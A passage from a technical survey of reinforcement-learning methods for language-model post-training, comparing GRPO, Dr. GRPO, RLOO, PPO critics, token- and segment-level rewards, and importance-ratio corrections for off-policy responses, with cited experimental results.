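Whether the division is a fault depends on the goal. If the only goal is a high average success rate, Dr. GRPO or RLOO is preferable in theory. But extra weight on hard prompts may help the policy begin to improve on them. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. However, the simulation modeled each prompt as a single adjustable success probability, so it can't show what happens when prompts share a network.

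*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and proposes dividing by the mean reward. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights become 3 and three times −1. As the number of responses grows, this method approaches the gradient of log p. With few responses, it puts less weight on ∇p. For p = 0.01 and 16 responses, averaging the gradients of the correct responses gives ∇p a weight of about 15, compared with 100 in the gradient of log p. Generating more responses therefore changes the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The paper reports that the method did at least as well as RLOO and GRPO in all its tests. On mathematics problems, it reports up to 20 times the efficiency of GRPO when many responses are sampled and a perfect verifier picks a correct one.

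The argument for log p is that supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the right label, and here the correct answer is the label. Davis and Recht are sceptical because a prompt may have many correct responses, in which case log p is no longer the log-probability of a single label. This objection is stronger for programming, where many different programs pass the tests, than for a mathematics problem with a single final answer, where one can treat the different solutions as routes to the same label. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself. They add that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum with all of them, a success probability of 1 on every prompt. The functions would then differ only in how training reaches that optimum, although a real model with limited training may never reach it.

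With a reward model, the division can also amplify noise. Four responses that score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 get the same GRPO weights as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the reward model was fitted to inconsistent human judgements, a difference of 0.01 may mean nothing, but GRPO updates the policy as strongly as if one response had been right and the others wrong. RLOO's weights would be a hundred times smaller for the first group than for the second. REINFORCE++ avoids this problem when most groups in the batch show larger differences, because it divides every prompt's weights by the same number, which works like changing the learning rate. But its baseline is also shared across prompts, so it has the same weakness as a moving average when prompts vary in difficulty.

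### Dividing by length

GRPO also divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong responses each have a weight of −0.58, every token gets a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. The policy therefore learns to prefer long wrong responses to short wrong ones. For right responses the preference is reversed, because each token of a short response gets a larger positive weight.

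Dividing by the response length |y| turns the subtracted term into b/|y|. This depends on the sampled response, so the proof for baselines no longer applies, and the term's contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. The policy is in effect trained on a different reward, which penalizes a wrong response less the longer it is.

The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias accounts for part of the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had started to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, responses grew less and wrong ones were considerably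 shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the result fits the bias that the formula predicts. Responses still grew somewhat under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so longer responses may also have been useful.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every training text has the same length and the division doesn't have this effect. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), another modification of GRPO, divides by the total length of all responses in the group, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In a group with one response of 100 tokens and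 one of 1,000, every token has a weight of 1/1,100. Long wrong responses are therefore no longer penalised less per token than short ones in the same group, but tokens in a group with many tokens still have less weight than tokens in a group with few.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, every RLOO and GRPO weight is zero, and the computation used to generate those responses is largely wasted. With k responses that each either succeed, with probability p, or fail, the probability of this is pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ. For eight responses, it is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 43% at 90% and 66% at 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that about 44% of groups of eight would get identical rewards.

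DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so this doesn't change the average direction of the update. Replacing them makes the update larger and less noisy, but requires generating more responses. Skipping prompts that are already too easy or still too hard would avoid this extra generation, but that requires predicting which prompts those are, and they change as the policy improves.

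With a moving-average baseline, a group of responses that all get the same reward can still produce a gradient. If all four responses are wrong and the moving average is 0.5, each response gets a weight of −0.5. The update then makes those four responses less likely, but doesn't indicate what the policy should write instead.

### Whether GRPO is supervised fine-tuning

The REINFORCE update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on responses the model wrote itself, except for the weight on each response. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples.

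They assume that in language-model training a state is the sequence of tokens so far and the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens. They argue that these two assumptions together turn the MDP into a contextual bandit. They then simplify the GRPO objective by dropping the KL penalty and assuming that the policy has changed so little since sampling that clipping never takes effect. Because every token in a response has the same advantage, they move it outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage. The simplified objective is therefore a weighted sum of log-probabilities, and maximizing it makes correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

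Samineni and colleagues tested simplified methods that give right and wrong responses equal weight. The table shows the methods' percentage accuracies for two Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and in Countdown the model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

| | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
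| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Right responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Right and wrong responses | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

The method that uses both kinds of response came close to GRPO in most cases. It also came close on GSM8K with two larger models, scoring 83.7% to GRPO's 82.4% with Deepseek-math-7B-Instruct and 91.5% to GRPO's 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. This suggests that GRPO's exact weights are not very important on these tasks.

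It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The closest match to GRPO also trains on wrong responses with a negative sign, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning never does. It samples from the current policy as well, so the training data change whenever the policy does. An algorithm with these two features is a policy gradient with slightly different weights. The version most like supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on right responses, fell 18 points behind GRPO on Countdown with the larger model, though it was ahead with the smaller one.

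With a single reward at the end and no discounting, REINFORCE gives all tokens the same credit even in the MDP description, so spreading the reward evenly over the tokens is not an extra assumption that makes the problem degenerate. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to this even split combined with the division by length. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the division is responsible, since Dr. GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage but, without the division by length, largely avoids the growth.

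The experiments leave other gaps. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored zero on Countdown with every method, so that result can't be used to compare them. Samineni and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500 problems. The model scored 40.8% before training, 34.0% after training with GRPO, and 49.4% after training with the simplified method. They describe the simplified method's performance as slightly higher, but a 15-point gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods are equivalent.

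Samineni and colleagues also suggest that these methods may only refine abilities that the base model already has. The similarity between the update rules isn't enough to show whether this is true. Repeated small updates on a policy's own samples could take it far from the starting model or keep it close, whether or not each update is called supervised learning.

### One question and one response at a time

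If RLHF is a bandit problem, the simplest bandit method ought to work at least in easy cases. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a single mathematics problem. They sampled one response per step and used its reward of 1 or 0 directly as the weight, with no baseline. They kept a very small KL penalty and PPO's clipping.

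All three models learned their training problem. Llama's success rate on a GSM8K problem rose from about 10% to 100% in around 200 steps, and its accuracy on the separate MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. One problem can't have taught the model that much mathematics, so a large part of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in the form the verifier accepts. OLMo did not improve on the test set.

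Hu and colleagues then added components one at a time. Using four responses per step instead of one roughly halved the number of steps Llama needed, to about 100, but doubled the total number of responses. Test accuracy did not improve. They also tried GRPO's weights, calculating them from four responses but applying them to only one so that the number of training samples stayed the same. This made the learning curves less stable, and test accuracy again did not improve.

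GRPO's weights did help with very hard problems, those that the model solved less than 5% of the time at the start. Without them, the models still learned the problem in about 400 steps, but test accuracy then fell below its starting level. With them, two of the five Llama runs and three of the five Qwen runs avoided this collapse. A likely reason is that plain rewards still give each response a weight of 1 when every response is right, so training keeps narrowing the distribution around whichever solutions the policy happens to sample. GRPO's weights are zero when all four responses are right. The collapse mostly came when the policy reached a success rate of 100%, which fits this explanation.

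Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 made training fail, even though it doesn't change the average gradient, since subtracting 1 from every reward is the same as using a constant baseline of 1. Llama and Qwen ended up with rewards near −1, so they were getting the training problem wrong nearly every time, and their test accuracy kept falling.

The size of the action space is a plausible explanation. With rewards of 1 and 0, only right responses change the policy, and each one becomes more likely, along with similar responses. With rewards of 0 and −1, only wrong responses change it, and each one becomes less likely. If there were only two responses, all the lost probability would go to the right one, but a language model has an astronomical number of other wrong responses, and a single update can easily move much of the probability to them. Both sets of rewards give the same update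 on average over all responses, but a training run samples only a few hundred, and the policy may deteriorate before the updates average out.

ReMax produces the same weights, 0 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones, whenever its greedy response is right. But if the policy deteriorates until its greedy response is wrong, the weights become 1 and 0, and training reinforces right responses. A constant baseline of 1 lacks this safeguard. The wrong-only method of Samineni and colleagues also never reinforces right responses. It collapsed on Countdown but worked on GSM8K, so negative weights alone don't always cause failure.

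Hu and colleagues conclude that baselines and larger groups matter less than most papers claim when the model is good and the problem is moderately difficult. Their experiment supports this for one problem at a time, so it doesn't test the main reason for a prompt-dependent baseline, which is that prompts differ in difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation also loses most of its purpose with a single question, because maximising any increasing function of p then amounts to maximising p, as Davis and Recht point out. Hu and colleagues also used a verifier, whose 0 for a wrong response is a natural zero point. A reward model has no such point, so a single score doesn't show whether a response deserves a positive or a negative weight.

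## Whether a learned value function and token-level credit help

REINFORCE and similar methods give every token in a response the same weight. If a proof of 100 tokens goes wrong at token 51, the update penalises the correct first half as much as the mistake. A learned value function, or critic, can in principle give them different credit, and it can also make the gradient less noisy. But a critic is a second model to store and train, and its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Experiments on short responses mostly favour leaving it out. On long chains of reasoning, a standard critic fails badly, although a carefully trained one may be worth using.

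### Two ways to use a critic

Suppose the policy's chance of finishing the proof correctly is 80% until a mistake at token 51 lowers it to 10%. The verifier gives the finished proof a 0. The table shows each token's advantage for a critic that knows these chances exactly, with no discounting and no KL penalty.

| | Tokens 1–50 | Token 51 | Tokens 52–99 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole response | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
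| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |

At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise to the gradient but don't bias it. Subtracting this baseline removes the penalty on tokens after the mistake, which could hardly have saved the proof, but not on the tokens before it. The penalty on those earlier tokens is offset only on average, by other responses in which the same opening leads to a correct proof.

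When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions also replace part of the reward, which is called bootstrapping. At λ = 0, if the critic is accurate, nearly all of the penalty falls on token 51, where the mistake is. But if the critic's predicted value doesn't drop until token 70, the penalty falls on token 70 instead, and sampling more responses won't correct this.

The potential benefit of token-level credit grows with response length. When all tokens share one advantage, each adds its own noise to the gradient, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. By this estimate, a response of 6,000 tokens gives a gradient with 100 times the variance of one from 60 tokens, even if both depend on the same few decisions. A perfect critic would give most tokens an advantage near zero and leave only the noise from the decisive ones. But long responses are also harder for real critics,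 because the reward they must predict is further away.

### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues tested which parts of PPO matter in RLHF. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons for training a reward model, and the dialogue dataset has 112,000. For each combination of dataset and model, all methods that needed a reward model used the same one.

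Ahmadian and colleagues first tested PPO on the Llama dialogue task with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower setting. On this task, bootstrapping hurt more by adding bias than it helped by reducing noise. They attribute this to the strength of the starting model, which makes destructively large updates unlikely.

Clipping hardly mattered either. On average, it applied to less than 5% of the loss for every dataset and model. Switching it off for both policy and critic made no meaningful difference, and also removing the importance ratio, at λ = 1, slightly improved the reward if anything. This result depends on how much one reuses the data, and Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in PPO's robot experiments.

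With λ = 1 and no clipping or ratios, PPO becomes the method labeled "token-level policy gradient" in the table below. This method still treats each token as an action and trains a critic, but uses the critic only as a baseline. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a moving average of all rewards. GPT-4 judged each method's responses to 1,000 test prompts against reference responses from the datasets, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

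| | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. The results support this, since REINFORCE ignores partial responses and scores at least as well as the token-level gradient. The results are much weaker evidence that treating tokens as actions does harm, because REINFORCE leads by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and the standard error of such a difference with 1,000 prompts is about two points.

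Two other changes bring larger gains. Switching from PPO to the token-level gradient adds 10.1 points on average, and since removing clipping had little effect, most of this probably comes from no longer bootstrapping. Switching from REINFORCE to RLOO with four responses adds another 7.3 points. RLOO uses a separate baseline for each prompt instead of one shared by all prompts, but some of the gain may come from extra data, since it draws four responses per prompt and REINFORCE draws one.

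A learned critic surprisingly did no better as a baseline than a moving average, even though a good critic would account for some prompts being harder than others, which a moving average doesn't. One possible reason is that the critic had little time to learn. The Pythia runs lasted 600 steps for summaries and 393 for dialogue, and the policy was changing while the critic learned. RLOO's baseline needs no learning, so it is useful from the first step.

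### Doubts about the tuning of PPO

PPO did suspiciously badly on the Llama dialogue task. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. In one example, a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, and the PPO model replied in a single sentence that this can cause muscle soreness or injury. The RLOO model gave the same reason, attributed it to strain and inflammation, and advised the user to stretch gradually. GPT-4 chose the more helpful response, so such short replies naturally lost.

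GPT-4's bias towards longer responses doesn't fully explain the gap, because PPO also got the lowest score from the reward model, and that score is what it was trained to maximise. The optimisation went wrong, possibly because of the settings rather than the algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and the token-level gradient, and three for RLOO. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that PPO and ReMax reached the same average reward when used to train Llama2-7B.

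In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how much the settings can matter. They started with an ordinary PPO implementation and a batch size of 64, then added three changes one after another: normalising the advantages, using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy in training. They trained CodeLlama-34B for the programming benchmarks APPS and CodeContests, and Llama2-7B for dialogue.

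| | APPS, introductory, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1000 | Dialogue, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

The simplest version of PPO did nearly as well as the best one on dialogue, but on introductory programming problems it halved the model's success rate, while the best version raised it by about six points. Someone who tuned PPO on dialogue might never notice that it was badly set up for code. The gains also depended on the size of the model. With CodeLlama-7B, even the best version scored 29.4% on the introductory problems, below the model's 30.0% before reinforcement learning.

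Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that they fixed λ at 1, so their critic never replaced any of the actual reward. Their successful PPO is therefore the token-level policy gradient from the earlier table with clipping and normalisation added, which brings their results closer to those of Ahmadian and colleagues. This PPO beat DPO and similar methods, but the experiments didn't include REINFORCE or RLOO. They show that PPO without bootstrapping can work well on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but they don't show that the critic helped.

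### Critics for long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained such a model with standard PPO on competition mathematics. Its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the answer, regardless of the response's length, so the cause had to be the advantages that PPO assigned to the tokens.

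Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model, as most PPO implementations do. Both models read a text and output a number, but the reward model has learned to score only finished responses, and it tends to score an unfinished response lower the more of it is missing. A critic should predict how the finished response will score.

For example, suppose that the true expected reward stays at 0.5 throughout a 300-token response, while the copied critic's prediction rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5. Each token then appears to raise the expected reward by 0.001. At λ = 0.95, these errors add up to an advantage of about 0.02 for a token in the first half, but only about 0.008 for one ten places before the end. The true advantage is zero throughout, so the estimates are too high for every token, and more so for early ones. Yuan and colleagues measured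 the same pattern in their model and argue that it pushes the policy towards short responses.

This might also explain PPO's 16.5-token responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, if their critic started as a copy of the reward model. Such a critic would shorten responses, and methods that didn't bootstrap produced much longer ones on the same task.

The second problem is that the critic learns too little from the reward. PPO implementations normally use λ = 0.95 for the critic's training targets as well as for the policy's advantages. With this setting, almost none of the final reward reaches tokens more than 100 positions before the end. At those tokens, the critic trains mostly on its own later predictions, and errors in those predictions spread to earlier tokens.

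Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. Their algorithm, Value-Calibrated PPO or VC-PPO, first trains the critic by itself:

1. Sample many responses from a fixed policy, such as the supervised model.
2. Train the critic to predict the final reward from every position in these responses.
3. Stop when its predictions have become accurate, and start reinforcement learning with this critic.

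During reinforcement learning, VC-PPO uses λ = 0.95 for the policy and λ = 1 for the critic, so the critic always learns from actual rewards. Yuan and colleagues argue that noise in the critic's targets matters less here than in robotics, because a response has one well-defined score, while a return in robotics adds up many noisy rewards. They keep the lower λ for the policy because it makes training converge faster.

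They also claim that any critic can supply the values for the policy's advantages without adding bias, but this is true only of the prediction that PPO subtracts as a baseline. At λ = 0.95, the advantage also contains predictions for later positions, and errors in those predictions can bias it. VC-PPO makes the critic more accurate, which reduces this bias without removing it. That is probably enough in practice.

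On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), VC-PPO raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0. Removing either of its two changes made the results worse. This is strong evidence that standard critics fail on long responses and can be repaired, but it doesn't show that a repaired critic is better than having no critic.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same laboratory at ByteDance, addresses that comparison more directly. It argues that methods without a critic have a lower ceiling on complex reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin a solution and they can't identify that step. It keeps both of VC-PPO's changes and adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of each response:

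λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where α is a constant. If α is 0.1, λ is 0.99 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for one of 10,000. A token one tenth of the response away from the end then receives the final reward with a weight of about 0.37 in both cases. With a fixed λ of 0.95, the weight would be close to zero in both. Even with the adjustment, tokens near the beginning get almost none of the final reward directly, so they still depend on the critic's accuracy.

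VAPO, trained from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 after 5,000 updates. Standard PPO scored about 5, and DAPO, which has no critic, scored about 50. Repeated runs of VAPO gave similar results, and none crashed.

The ten-point lead over DAPO is the best evidence here in favour of a critic, but the critic is not the only difference, since VAPO also adds an imitation loss that trains the policy to reproduce its own correct responses. VAPO takes other components from DAPO, such as a higher upper limit for clipping and equal weights for all tokens in a batch. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so ten points correspond to three of them. The gap between DAPO and standard PPO is far larger and leaves little doubt that, on long responses, having no critic is better than having an ordinary one.

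### Estimating values by sampling

A policy can also provide token-level values without a critic. For example, one can estimate the value of a half-finished proof by letting the policy finish it several times and averaging the rewards. The VinePPO algorithm does this from intermediate points in a response, then computes the advantage of a step from the difference between the average rewards before and after it.

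These estimates are right on average for the current policy, however much it has changed, which no learned critic can guarantee. But they are noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an average over 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of almost 18 points. The method would therefore detect a step that ruins a proof, but usually not one that lowers the chance of success by five points.

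Sampling values also requires a lot of generation. For a solution with 20 equally long steps, sampling 16 continuations from the start of each step takes about as many tokens as generating 170 complete solutions. RLOO could use the same budget for larger groups or more prompts. Sampled values are most attractive when a few steps decide the outcome and identifying those steps from whole-response rewards would take a great many samples. They can also be used to check a critic by comparing its predictions with sampled averages at a few positions, which doesn't require sampling throughout training.

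### Rewards for parts of a response

Critics and resampling both try to divide up a reward that arrives at the end, whereas a process reward model scores the steps themselves. For mathematics, such models typically learn from solutions in which people have marked each step right or wrong. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) points out that such marking is hard for summaries or conversations. People can say which of two responses they prefer, but they have no clear standard for judging a single sentence.

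Adding a process reward's step scores to the final reward changes the training objective, whereas a critic's predictions affect only how PPO estimates the gradient. If the step scores are inaccurate, the policy may learn to write many plausible steps without reaching the right answer.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtain token rewards from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. They argue that RLHF uses PPO badly, because PPO expects a reward for each step but receives a meaningful one only at the end. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a separate policy on the comparisons with DPO. The reward for each token is then

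β₁ · log(π_DPO(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)),

where β₁ sets its size. A token earns a positive reward if the DPO policy finds it more likely than the reference policy does. RTO subtracts the usual KL penalty, adds the score of a small reward model at the last token, and trains the policy on the result with PPO.

Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for token rewards. They consider a learner searching for the best response, which an ideal policy favours. The learner's reward is the log-probability, under that policy, of either each whole response or each token. With A possible tokens at each of H positions, they show that whole-response rewards require up to Aᴴ attempts. If the ideal policy gives the best response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), token rewards require only about A^(ξ+1). Once the probability of a partial response falls below A^(−ξ), no continuation can be the best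 response, so the learner can discard them all.

The count in the proof appears to omit a factor for length. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, 20 positions and a best response whose probability is close to 1, the formula gives about ten attempts. But the learner may have to rule out nine wrong tokens at each position, which takes up to 181 attempts. That is still far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible responses, so the contrast still holds.

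A bigger limitation is that the learner receives the true token rewards, which nobody has in RLHF. Much like the earlier theory of process rewards, the result compares learning from more feedback with learning from less. It doesn't show that describing the same feedback token by token makes learning easier. A second theorem starts from comparisons of whole responses and assumes that each token's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Adding up the features of all tokens gives the features of the response, so a bandit learner could fit exactly the same reward model.

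The experiments are more informative. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a supervised version of Llama-3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model to judge responses. The table shows win rates adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
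| RTO's rewards, all paid at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Token rewards that add up to the reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three versions with RTO's rewards give each response the same total, so they have the same best policy. They differ only in when the policy receives the reward, yet giving it token by token scores about six or seven points higher than giving it all at the end. Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. These results are evidence that token-level credit can speed up learning even though the objective is a bandit objective.

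In the last row, the method subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards again at the final token, so that the total equals the reward model's score. Researchers call this reward shaping. To see why it helps, write Φ(sₜ) for the sum of the DPO rewards up to state sₜ, and set it to zero once the response is finished. The critic's error signal becomes

δₜ = rₜ + [V(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)].

This is the same signal that ordinary PPO would compute with V + Φ as its critic. The shaped rewards therefore give PPO a critic that starts training with information about partial responses, much as VC-PPO does by training the critic in advance. The gain over ordinary PPO may be better evidence of the usual critic's poor quality than of anything about the bandit description. The gap could also come partly from the reward models, which had 8 billion parameters for ordinary PPO and 1 billion for the shaped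 version.

Tokens may be too small a unit for rewards. A tokeniser can split a word into pieces such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on what follows. Yin and colleagues therefore divide responses into segments of up to about twenty tokens. They start a new segment wherever the supervised model is very uncertain about the next token, assuming that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. They train a reward model to score each segment so that a response's average score predicts which response people preferred.

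They compared this with rewards for single tokens, sentences and whole responses on three models. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini, supervised | Llama-3-8B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
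| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best in every case, so dividing the reward more finely is not always better. Token rewards beat whole-response rewards on the two supervised models, but on Phi3-mini, which had already gone through preference training, they scored less than a point higher on one benchmark and four points lower on the other.

The success of segment-level rewards also depended on how they were normalised. A segment's typical score varies with its position in the response, so Yin and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation that both depend on position. With no normalisation, or with one mean and standard deviation for all segments, the AlpacaEval score on Phi3-mini fell below 20, compared with 27.1 for whole-response rewards. One likely reason is that the reward model is trained on the average of the segment scores,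 whereas the policy is trained to maximise their sum. If typical scores are positive, the policy can raise the sum by writing more segments. Responses were indeed longer without the position-dependent correction, at over 2,400 characters compared with about 2,260.

PPO trained the policy in all of these comparisons, including those that Yin and colleagues label "bandit". That label means only that the reward arrives at the end of the response; PPO still uses a critic and computes an advantage for each token. The experiments thus show that PPO benefits from more frequent rewards. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues compared their methods with RLOO, which uses a single reward at the end but doesn't rely on a critic to propagate it to earlier tokens.

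## Reusing responses sampled from an older model

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but large-scale training nearly always uses responses from a slightly different one. In theory, importance ratios correct for the difference exactly, but the exact ratio for a response of thousands of tokens is too noisy to use. Practical algorithms therefore use corrections that are less noisy but introduce some bias.

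### Why the responses are out of date

One reason a model trains on responses from an older version of itself is that each batch is used for several updates. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that the length of the responses limits how fast a model can generate them, however much hardware one adds. To use more hardware, a laboratory samples a larger batch at once, splits it into mini-batches and updates the model on each in turn, so only the first update uses responses from the current model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from MiniMax, describes 16 updates per batch.

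Asynchronous training goes further, because some processors keep generating responses while others update the model, and the first group receives new weights only occasionally. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, a response can come from a policy up to five versions behind the current one. If new weights arrive in the middle of a long response, different versions of the model generate different parts of it.

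The policies can differ even when the weights are identical. Laboratories usually generate responses with one program, the sampler, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. As a result, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. During the training of MiniMax-M1, the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of about 0.9, and the reward did not grow. The team traced the mismatch mainly to the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

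Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small changes. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference or an update to the model can change which experts it activates, and the token's probability may then jump. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that one update to a 48-layer Qwen3 model changed roughly 10% of the experts it activated for the same response.

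### The exact correction and its noise

Let μ be the policy that wrote the responses, with the probabilities that the sampler computed, and π the current policy in the trainer. For any reward R,

E over π of R(x, y) = E over μ of [w · R(x, y)], where w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

If μ writes a right response half of the time and π would 80% of the time, each right response in the batch counts 1.6 times and each wrong one 0.4 times. The weighted average reward is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which matches π's success rate. This correction works for any contextual bandit, as long as μ has some chance of choosing every action that π might choose.

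For a language model, the ratio of the whole response is a product over its T tokens:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ).

Zheng, Lin and colleagues split each token's ratio further. With π_old for the trainer's probabilities at the weights that the sampler used,

ρₜ = [π_old(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ)] × [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)].

The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures staleness, the change in the weights since sampling.

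Because the token ratios are multiplied together, small differences compound over a long response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 on every token gives a ratio of about 21,000 for the whole response, while 0.99 on every token gives about 0.00004. The correction is still right on average, but a few responses with enormous weights dominate the estimate.

Effective sample size measures the damage as the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A batch of 1,000 responses then has an effective sample size of about 780 if each response has 100 tokens, and about 80 if each has 1,000. At 10,000 tokens, a single response usually dominates the batch.

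### The same fault in recommender systems

A company can evaluate a new recommendation policy using the logs of its old one by multiplying each logged reward by the same ratio, π(a | x)/μ(a | x), a method called inverse-propensity scoring. With thousands or millions of items, the old policy shows most of them very rarely, and dividing by such small probabilities makes the weights extremely large, as Aouali (2026) explains in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*.

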